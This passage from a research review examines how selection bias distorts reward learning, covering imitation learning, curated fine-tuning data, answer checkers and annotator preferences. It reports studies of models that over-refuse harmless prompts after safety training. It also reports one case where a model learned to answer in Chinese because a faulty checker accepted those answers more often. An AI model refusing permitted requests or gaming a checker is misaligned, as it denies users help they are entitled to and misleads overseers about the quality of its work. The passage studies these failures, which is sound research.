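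Another experiment deliberately introduced selection bias. The demonstrations for the lifting task showed cube-shaped objects around the banana, while the learner practiced among rectangular blocks, so no demonstration contained a scene like the learner's. The PU method still did better than GAIL, probably because of the lower limit on the estimated loss on bad behavior. This limit forces the discriminator to accept some of the learner's behavior, and the runs that look most like a successful lift are the easiest to accept. The PU formula alone doesn't explain the result, because its target is also zero for any scene missing from the demonstrations.

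The method still relies on the SCAR assumption that the demonstrations are representative of all successes. In the two-grip example, the formula's target for a lift from the side is y(x)e(x)/c, or one sixth, even though the lift is certain to be a success. With a cut-off of one half, the discriminator would class it as a failure. All the demonstrations in these experiments came from a trained policy, so the experiments don't test what happens when demonstrators have different habits.

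The loss also needs the class prior π, here the share of successes in the learner's stored experience. Xu and Denil note that this share should rise as the learner improves, but they keep π fixed and choose it by trial. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the discriminator classify nearly everything as a failure, and higher values as a success.

A fixed prior makes the scores too generous early in training and too strict later. If the demonstrations were representative, the target score would be y(x) multiplied by the chosen prior and divided by the true one. With a chosen prior of 0.5, any state with more than a 10 percent chance of success gets the top score when only 5 percent of the stored experience is successful. When all of it is successful, a state certain to succeed gets only 0.5. The size of the reward changes, although the order of states doesn't. Xu and Denil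 suspect that the constantly changing data contribute to the late decline, and they leave an adaptive prior to future work.

### Reference answers as demonstrations for language models

Many language-model datasets pair each question with one reference answer, written by a person or a stronger model. Self-play fine-tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model to prefer the reference answer to its own answer, then repeats this with answers from the updated model. Like GAIL, it always treats the model's own answers as worse, even when they are good.

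Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behavior, is the other forerunner. According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar had earlier trained a classifier in this way and used it as a reward model for best-of-n selection. Unlike GAIL, their method did not train the classifier and the language model jointly against each other.

Cai and colleagues included a baseline that closely resembles self-play fine-tuning. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In each of three rounds, the model answered every question once, and DPO treated the reference answer as better than the model's. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4 percent after the first round to 32.5 after the second and 32.2 after the third.

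At the start of the first round, the model already solved 40.7 percent of the test puzzles. If it did about as well on the training puzzles, roughly two in five of its "worse" answers were correct. Many puzzles have more than one solution, so a correct answer can differ from the reference. Penalizing correct answers may explain part of the drop, although repeated DPO can also harm a model in other ways.

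#### Allowing a tie

RARO, a method proposed by Cai and colleagues, shows a critic the reference answer and the model's answer side by side. The critic either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or calls a tie. In the main experiments on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 math problems, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The model received 1 if the critic picked its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

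With these rewards, the critic does best by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure. A good answer that is hard to distinguish from the reference therefore earns 0.6 rather than 0. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70 percent of cases.

On DeepMath, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5 percent accuracy when trained with RARO, 42.3 percent when fine-tuned on the reference answers, and 66.2 percent when trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic check of each answer. The evidence that the tie option helps is weaker. Removing it from the 1.5-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 38.6 percent, but each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the two vary independently, the gap is about one standard error.

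A tie also depends on whether the critic can identify the expert's answer, not on whether the answers are equally good. If the reference answers have a distinctive style, the critic can get its full reward by detecting that style, and a correct answer in another style gets no reward. The critic would even be rewarded for rejecting an answer better than the expert's.

#### Counting matching answers as good

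Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also label the model's whole chain of reasoning as positive if its final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are model answers that don't match and expert solutions that the researchers corrupted, for example by changing a number or flipping an arithmetic sign. Both the positives and the negatives then include text by the expert and by the model, so the author's style is a poorer guide to the label.

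In a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31 percent of the problems when its training counted every expert solution as good and every model solution as bad. Counting model solutions with matching answers as good raised this to 56 percent. The correlation between the learned reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

Adding corrupted expert solutions brought that correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. Accuracy stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The large gain came from no longer labeling correct answers as bad, so this is the most direct evidence among these language-model studies that the naive labeling does harm.

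On a math problem with one right answer, comparing the final answer with the expert's gives nearly the same information as an external verifier, which Fanconi and colleagues say the method does not need. A poem or a piece of advice has no final answer to compare. Matching final answers also leaves some errors in place, as Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge, because faulty reasoning can reach the right answer and partly correct reasoning can reach the wrong one.

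#### Weighting answers by their likeness to a teacher's

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* has no hard negatives at all. The student model reads the teacher's one answer and then scores each of its own candidate answers to the same prompt. It also scores the teacher's answer, as a reference point. If rₖ is the score of candidate k minus the score of the teacher's answer, the candidate's weight is proportional to

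σ(γrₖ) · exp(rₖ/τ),

where γ and τ control how sharply the weights favor high scores. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward these weights. A good candidate can keep a large weight even though nobody labeled it. The method takes its view of the data from PU learning, but the training loss contains neither the PU risk nor a class prior.

The paper compares several ways of using the same teacher answers. A judge model compared each 7-billion-parameter student's answers with GPT-4o's, and the table gives the student's win rate on two kinds of math problem.

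| Training after initial fine-tuning | Counting and probability | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| DPO, teacher's answer preferred to student's | 46.2% | 45.7% |
| DPO, student's answers ranked against each other | 53.8% | 63.3% |
| Soft weights on student's answers | 57.8% | 72.4% |

Always preferring the teacher's answer made the student worse than it would have been with no further training, and the same happened on both creative-writing tasks. The two DPO versions use the same algorithm and differ in which answers they mark as rejected, so the treatment of the student's own answers probably matters a lot. But the version that ranks the student's answers also gets more comparisons from each prompt, which could explain some of the gain.

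The paper proves that the weights rank the candidates in the same order as their scores. But the student produces those scores, so the proof doesn't show that better answers get more weight. The student uses the teacher's answer as a guide to style as well as correctness, so if the teacher always solves geometry problems with coordinates, a correct proof without them could still score low.

### Value models trained mostly on successful robot runs

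GAIL underrates the learner's successes because it treats all of the learner's behavior as bad. A value model trained only on videos of successful runs is prone to the opposite error, because it can fit the data by predicting success for everything.

Lee and colleagues ran into this imbalance when they trained vision-language models, which take video and text as input, to watch a robot and rate its progress on a task from 1 to 5. Every recording from Open X-Embodiment was a successful demonstration, so each received a 5. Their other source, RoboArena, contains real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures, with progress scores from human evaluators, but all of the attempts come from one robot platform.

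They made failures out of the successful recordings in two ways.

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction. Paired with "clean the pot", the same video is a failure. Language models wrote the new instructions, including some that the video would only partly satisfy.
- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the video ends before the robot has finished.

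Another model checked each new example against a scoring rubric and rejected those that didn't fit. People then verified every example in the test set. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of the data and measured its mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true scores.

| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
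|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Same, plus changed instructions and cut videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding both kinds of made-up failure cut the overall error from 1.450 to 0.845. Without them, the model did worse on the benchmark overall than it did with no reward training. This is probably because only RoboArena videos had scores below 5, so the model could learn to give a high score to any video that looked like it came from another source. GAIL's discriminator takes a similar shortcut when it uses the lighting to identify the expert.

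The improvement is narrower than the overall figures suggest. Most of the benchmark outside RoboArena uses failures made with the same two techniques as those in the training data. On RoboArena's natural attempts, the error was 0.797 without the made-up failures and 0.806 with them. The made-up failures helped the model handle more robots and instructions, but there is no sign that they improved its judgment of real failures on a platform where it had already trained on some.

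Lee and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the full mixture, as the reward for a real robot arm. Over 20 trials per task, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 percent, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 percent. With rewards from a human, the arm reached 75 and 90 percent. They did not repeat the experiment with a reward model trained without the made-up failures, so the results don't show how much those failures contributed.

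Changing the instructions or cutting the videos still leaves a competent robot that never drops the pepper. *DenseReward* (2026) instead generates failures and recoveries in simulation. Leaving out the failed runs raised its model's mean absolute error by about 62 percent, from 0.0809 to 0.1312. Simulated failures can show a robot losing its grip, but someone still has to decide which mistakes to simulate.

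Reward models for robots still learn mostly from successful demonstrations and synthetic negatives, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The overview finds that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object put in the wrong place. Larger models in the same series score about the same as smaller ones, so scale alone doesn't close such gaps. Even VLAC-Cut, a model trained on runs with failures and recoveries, misses most cases where a robot undoes something it had already achieved. The overview calls for training on real failures and raises the question of what kind of label each cause of failure needs.

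Some newer systems already use real runs that went badly. *FIERCE* (2026) describes Robometer as learning from successful, suboptimal and failed runs. It combines progress within a run with comparisons between runs. In the examples in *Robometer* (2026), its predicted progress falls sharply after a drop or spill and stays low when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task.

Runs with an unknown outcome need separate treatment, because calling them failures would repeat the naive model's mistake. *Event2Reward* (2026) puts them in their own category, and its model can still learn from the order of events within these runs, such as the gripper getting closer to a cup, without a label for how the run ended. But the dataset labels a run a failure if the robot hasn't finished when the recording stops, so a slow robot that was about to succeed gets the same label as one that dropped the cup.

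## What do curated sets of exemplar answers leave out?

People who curate answers for language models often publish their selection rules, whereas demonstrators rarely write down their habits. Each rule is part of a propensity function, which gives an answer's probability of being selected. If a curator drops every answer under 1,200 characters, those answers have a propensity of zero, however good they are.

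Developers mostly use curated answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to make each exemplar more probable. Fine-tuning has no unlabeled pool and treats no answer as bad, so its error differs from the naive model's. Fine-tuning pulls the trained model toward the mix of answers in the exemplars, where the kinds the curator favors are overrepresented.

### The filters behind LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They believed that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style, so they wanted varied prompts with answers in one style. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit fiction forum and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

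The Stack Exchange rules are explicit enough to show which good answers could never get in. The examples on the right are illustrations.

| Rule | Good answers with no chance of inclusion |
|---|---|
| The question makes sense from its title alone | Help with a piece of code that the asker pasted in |
| Only the top answer to each question | A second answer that works just as well |
| A score of at least 10 | A correct answer on a page that few people visit |
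| Between 1,200 and 4,096 characters | A one-line fix, or a long tutorial |
| No "I" or "my" | An account of how the writer solved the same problem |
| No mention of other answers | A correction of a mistake in an earlier answer |

These zeros apply only to Stack Exchange. The answers the researchers wrote average 334 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 525 for Stack Exchange, so the full set contains shorter answers. The wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens and supply about half of the answer text, although they are a fifth of the examples.

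The length and wording rules depend on features visible in the text, so on their own they would make the selection SAR. But the score reflects how many visitors liked an answer, which depends partly on its quality, and a model given only the text doesn't have the votes. That makes the selection at least partly SNAR.

The filters seemed to help. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and ChatGPT rated the first model's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. But the rating instructions reserved the top grade for answers made easy to read by devices such as headings and bullet points, and they rewarded extra detail. A filter that removes short answers would probably raise scores on that scale even if it didn't improve accuracy. The experiment also applied either all the filters or none,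 so it doesn't show whether banning "I" made any difference.

Once someone notices that a kind of answer is missing, a few examples can be enough to restore it. The 1,000 examples included no conversations. The model could still hold one, but in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Adding six examples with prescribed structures, such as a product page with set headings, greatly improved the model's answers to other prompts that called for a set structure. Pretraining had presumably taught the model most of what it needed. A reward model that scores a whole category of good answers at zero may not benefit from pretraining in the same way, because its training labels push those scores down.

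### Filters in recent open datasets

Language models now write many of the answers in fine-tuning sets, the rules have changed, and the sets are much larger. The text part of the *Apertus 1.5* (2026) mixture, for instance, has 3.7 million samples.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the filters for the reasoning examples behind an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They remove examples with

- unclear or non-commercial licenses,
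- unfinished reasoning,
- code that fails its tests, or answers that break the prompt's constraints,
- mentions of other model developers or of date cutoffs,
- too much repetition,
- too many Chinese characters, or Chinese political values, in the reasoning.

Some of these rules concern quality, but several have other purposes. A correct answer about another AI company could break the fourth rule, and sound reasoning written in Chinese would break the last. The developers also removed or reduced topics they considered irrelevant, including image requests and excess basic greetings, and report that the model's behavior improved "qualitatively".

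*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule. After discarding badly formatted samples and questions about the model itself, the developers kept only samples that scored 5 out of 5 on all five rating dimensions. If the five ratings are independent, an answer with a 90 percent chance of full marks on each dimension has a 59 percent chance of being kept, and one with a 70 percent chance on each has a 17 percent chance, so few good but imperfect answers remain. If the ratings track quality, this is the milder kind of selection, in which the propensity rises with quality and the ranking is preserved. In two-turn conversations, the developers dropped the second turn if it failed, so the set has fewer examples of follow-up questions that were difficult for the generating model.

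Different curators can favor opposite kinds of answer. LIMA's rules excluded short Stack Exchange answers, whereas *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) removed model-written answers of extreme length so that the rest matched a human dataset. The average length fell from 227 to 180 tokens, and all the cleaning steps together discarded about half the candidates. A dataset merged from several public ones combines such rules, and the merged file may not show which rule applied to which example.

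### Keeping only solutions that pass a check

Many math and coding sets come from rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and the developer keeps the ones that pass an automatic check. A perfect checker would pass every correct solution, so the propensity within the model's own output would be 1. The set would still overrepresent easy problems, because the model writes few correct solutions to hard ones. A problem it solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many exemplars as one it solves once in ten.

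Success rates vary widely between problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter math model solved about 40 percent of the problems in DeepMath almost every time and about 18 percent almost never. *Aryabhata* (2025), which covers a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, describes sampling four solutions per question. All four were wrong for 31,470 questions, so these questions were used only in reinforcement learning and not in fine-tuning.

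One remedy is to allow more attempts at hard problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, gives each problem 2 attempts, then 10 more if both fail, then another 100 if those fail too. A problem that the model solves on 2 percent of attempts has a 4 percent chance of entering the set after the first round and about a 90 percent chance after all three. Problems that the model can't solve are still left out. Among the hardest problems that do get in, a larger share of the "correct" solutions are probably lucky guesses.

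#### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Checkers also reject correct answers. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, and it may fail to match "0.5" with "1/2". The share of correct answers it accepts, its recall, is the label frequency c.

Rule-based checkers have fairly high recall on math. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), two of them accepted essentially no wrong answers and had a recall of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the dataset. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites the same work for a recall of only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. The figure was even lower in *General-Reasoner* (2025), where a rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent of a sample of 50,000 answers across many subjects that Google's Gemini model had judged correct. A checker based on a language model accepted 78.7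 percent. Lists and free text caused the most trouble.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest count of wrongly rejected math answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, then collected the 226,000 answers that a popular checker marked wrong even though they had the required answer box. Two language models rechecked these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5 percent) correct. A manual review of 200 found one error. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, not of all responses as the abstract states. The wrongly rejected answers are probably around a tenth of all correct answers, which fits the recall figures for math.

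The rejections depend heavily on format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. In one library's default setup, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the wrong rejections, and a period at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. The same setup rejected 37.5 percent of rewritten sets but no unreduced fractions. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the rates describe the checkers rather than any training set. One configuration also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, which violates the PU assumption that only good behavior gets labeled.

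A problem's difficulty, like an answer's format, can affect which correct answers are left out. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without reference answers and rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. Such a checker would remove about half of the model's few correct solutions to hard problems.

#### What recovering them is worth

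Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. They used it for reinforcement learning rather than to build a curated set, but the labeling problem is the same. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model after training on 5,000 questions with each checker.

| Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
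| HardVerify-Math (answers that are hard to check) | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Most of the gain is on the kind of answer that the old checker rejected. The researchers chose training questions on which it was known to fail, so a typical question set would probably benefit less. Restricting training to questions with easily checked answers is a common way to avoid checker errors, but it gives every awkward answer format a propensity of zero. It scored 53.0 percent on HardVerify-Math, worse than either option. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. They also cite a much more accurate checker that improved training by only 0.8 points, so better checking doesn't guarantee a much better model.

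The pattern of errors may matter more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into a checker on a simple task and found that the overall error rate was a poor guide to whether training would slow down, level off or collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one case from this work in which the checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The Chinese answers were more likely to be accepted, although they were no better.

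### Refusals as the exemplars for risky prompts

Curators also decide which type of good behavior to show. LIMA included 13 deliberately toxic or malicious prompts, each answered with a full or partial refusal. Refusing is right for many such prompts, but some harmless requests sound similar. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives the example "How can I kill a Python process?", where a good answer explains how to stop the program. If nearly all the exemplars for alarming prompts are refusals, safe and helpful answers like this one will almost never be labeled.

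*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Each training step on a harmful prompt also changes the model's response to other prompts it processes similarly. After safety training, models refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Early in training, one small model's probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent.

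*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the number and content of its safety examples. Some versions used only a statement of refusal, others only an explanation of why the request was harmful, and others both. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then complied with the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded like harmful ones.

| Safety examples | Refusal statement | Explanation | Both |
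|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 refusal statements, compliance fell to 16 percent. The extra refusals added almost no safety, since compliance with the harmful prompts in AdvBench was already 3 percent with 256 statements and fell to 1 percent with 2,048.

The explanation-only versions avoided most of this damage without adding any helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the missing answers can't be the whole cause of over-refusal. A stock refusal fits any prompt, which may be why models so easily extend it to harmless ones, while an explanation has to identify something harmful in the request. Similarly, when *Think Before Refusal* raised the share of safety examples with reasoning about the request from 0 to 100 percent in ten-point steps, false refusals fell steadily with no loss of safety.

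Other developers add the missing type of example directly. *FalseReject* (2025) mixes 1,300 examples meant to reduce over-refusal with 12,000 general ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes harmless prompts that look like attempts to trick the model, samples four answers to each, and uses one that isn't a refusal as the exemplar.

This second method also has a selection problem. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5 percent of the time, but 9 percent of the prompts dropped out because the model refused them all four times. If every prompt had been equally likely to draw a refusal, only about 0.1 percent would have dropped out. For every 100 prompts, the 9 that dropped out account for 36 of about 70 refusals, so roughly half of the unwanted refusals came from prompts that received no helpful exemplar.

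### Fine-tuning on curated data as reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on curated answers has a close mathematical relationship to reinforcement learning, which Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, used to improve it. Let p_ref(x) be the probability that the source of the candidate answers produces x, and p_θ(x) the probability that the model in training does. Let R(x) be 1 if the curator keeps x and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with R as the reward would maximize

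J(θ) = E_model[R(x)] = E_ref[(p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)) · R(x)].

The second form requires that the source could have produced every answer the model might give. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

J(θ) ≥ πc · E_kept[ln p_θ(x)] + constant,

where πc is the share of candidates that the curator keeps. The expectation on the right is what ordinary fine-tuning maximizes, so fine-tuning pushes up a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The two sides are equal when the model matches the source, and the gap widens as the model moves away from it.

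To narrow the gap, Qin and Springenberg weight each exemplar:

J(θ) ≥ πc · E_kept[(q(x)/p_ref(x)) · ln p_θ(x)] + constant.

The developer can choose any distribution for q, and the bound tightens as q approaches p_θ. In practice q is a slightly older copy of the model, so exemplars that the model has become more likely to produce during training get larger weights. Very large weights make training unstable, so the method limits them.

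Their toy example has two levers. Pulling the left one succeeds half the time, and pulling the right one always succeeds. If the data comes from pulling both levers equally often, two-thirds of the successes come from the right lever. A model fine-tuned on those successes therefore pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds on five out of six pulls. With importance weights, it learns to pull right every time.

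For the main experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated reasoning examples.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| MATH 500 | 94.4% | 94.8% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain means three more solved. The weights were also approximate, because the researchers had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the examples and used their own starting model as p_ref instead. In simulated control tasks, weighting improved results slightly overall. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the method as a baseline and found that its own alternative ended up performing better.

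Importance weighting corrects for the distance between the model and the source of the answers, but not for the curator's preferences. Among answers with features x, the average of R(x) is the labeling probability s(x) = y(x)e(x), so J measures how often the curator would keep the model's answers. A tighter bound brings training closer to maximizing that rate.

If the curator in the toy example instead keeps every success on the left but only a quarter of those on the right, the labeling probabilities become 0.5 and 0.25. Ordinary fine-tuning then produces a model that pulls left two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 67 percent of cases, worse than the source's 75 percent. With importance weights, the model learns to pull left every time, and its success rate falls to 50 percent. If the curator kept no successes on the right, both methods would teach the model to pull left.

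## What biases enter when annotators or users choose the good answers?

Curators often work from written rules, but annotators and users react to one answer at a time. Before an answer counts as good, someone has to judge it and then approve of it. If j(x) is the chance that anyone judges a good answer with features x, and m(x) is the chance that the judge then marks it as good, the propensity is

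e(x) = j(x) · m(x).

With paid annotation, the developer decides which answers people see and so controls j(x). The remaining bias is in m(x), for example when annotators favor long answers. When users volunteer reactions, they can distort both j(x) and m(x). A log of hearts records only the product of the two, so we can't tell from it whether users disliked a certain kind of good answer or didn't bother to react to it.

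A thumbs-down button adds some negative labels, but it doesn't fix j(x). Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language model whose estimated quality was 34 percent from raw ratings and 83 percent after correction. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The 83 percent comes from the filing that describes their own correction method, so it isn't an independent check. In their simulations, which used selection effects they chose, a plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 points.

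### What a comparison removes

In a pairwise comparison, the rejected answer is judged only against the other answer in the pair, so it may still be good. Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers are good, the two answers in a pair are independent, and annotators always pick a good answer over a bad one. Both answers are then good in 64 percent of pairs, so a developer who treated every rejected answer as bad would mislabel nearly two-thirds of them.

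Training on single labeled answers instead of pairs may do little harm to the ranking. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on these single answers had only 3 percent lower accuracy at predicting annotators' choices than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. But annotators had judged every answer in this dataset, so the experiment measured only the loss from splitting up the pairs. It didn't test feedback from users who react to one reply in a thousand.

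As shown earlier, an influence that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so it doesn't matter if users enjoy role-play and dread tax questions. The effect of differences between the answers, such as length or familiar wording, stays in the learned score as ln e. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the prompt can also change which answer people like. For example, readers usually want a summary to be more concise than a story, so a reward model can't ignore the prompt altogether.

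Developers sometimes discard comparisons on which annotators disagree, which adds another layer of selection. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs correctly predicted 70.9 percent of unanimous verdicts in a test set, and one trained on every pair, using one annotator's verdict chosen at random, predicted 71.0 percent. Dropping the disputed pairs made almost no difference to this score, but a test on unanimous pairs can't show what a model has learned about disputed ones.

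### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. Their model of the reward behind annotators' choices is

r = r_true + α · ln p_base + noise.

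The term p_base is the probability that a base model (a language model before alignment training) assigns to the answer, and it is used as a proxy for familiarity. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A positive α means that annotators tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers. In the notation used earlier, e is p_base raised to the power α.

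To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was rated more helpful. They repeated the test on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

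| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds of winning, per standard deviation of typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | × 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | × 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | × 1.47 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | × 1.83 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Selective judging doesn't explain it either, because every answer in these pairs had a rating. But two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A well-organized answer is probably more predictable to a base model and more useful to a reader, so part of α may reflect a real preference that a developer would want to keep.

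*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a check of five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This is weaker evidence because the check doesn't control for answer quality, and base models may simply assign higher probabilities to better answers. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

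#### From familiar answers to fewer answers

Aligned models often give a narrower range of answers than their base models, a problem known as mode collapse. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a model may tell the same one five times. Zhang and colleagues derive this from typicality bias by putting their reward into the formula for the best model that reinforcement learning can reach. The probability of each answer becomes proportional to

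p_base^γ · exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial model, which here is the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so answers that were already likely become likelier still. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes, familiarity breaks the tie.

The estimated α can't be used directly in this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, the formula would give a γ of 6.7, but the right value for 200-token answers is about 1.03. The effect is still large, because an answer one standard deviation more typical has 1.42 times the odds of winning a comparison, and training raises that factor to the power 1/β, making it about 33.

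Factors other than biased preferences also affect diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more diverse than its target, depending on the model and dataset.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, or asking the model for several answers along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did. In a later test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Either prompt can show that the aligned model is still able to produce less common answers, but not that annotators' tastes are the reason it rarely gives them.

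### Length, position and format

Long answers often win comparisons, but they may also contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from useful information with math questions, because a correct solution can be short or long. A language model expanded correct answers to an average of 477 words. Under the paper's standard, a reward model may prefer detail but should never prefer a wrong answer because of length alone.

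*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used regression to estimate how length affects reward models' choices. On a task about utilitarian judgments, every model analyzed favored the longer candidate, and each extra token raised the log-odds of choosing it by 0.07 to 0.14. At that rate, ten extra tokens would multiply the odds by two to four. Yet the models' estimated accuracy on candidates of equal length was within three points of their ordinary accuracy, so this bias had little effect on how often they were right.

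Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of annotators. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared such judges with people in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 points more than humans did, while Phi-4-mini favored them by 2.0 points less. These differences exclude any preference for length that people share with the judge, whether people like the extra content or are merely impressed by bulk, so they don't measure the annotators' own bias.

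The judges also tended to prefer whichever response came first. When they rated overall quality with the responses in both orders, they chose the first position both times in 16.4 percent of comparisons and the second position both times in 5.4 percent. Showing responses in random order stops this bias from favoring any kind of answer. Length bias has no equally simple fix, because length is part of the answer itself.

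Some influences on human votes don't appear in the text. Visitors to compar:IA, a French government website, vote between two chatbots' answers, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that a faster response may seem more fluent or reliable. A reward model trained on the votes receives only the text. If the faster chatbots also had a recognizable style, the model would learn to favor that style, even though the voters had been influenced by speed.

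*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the comparison data. But a feature can also spread for reasons other than a skew in the data. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, and the chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

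### Learning from hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from their heart-prediction model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. This shows that the model predicts well how likely users are to give a heart, but not that it measures quality.

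They then used the predictions, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Users were randomly assigned to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.
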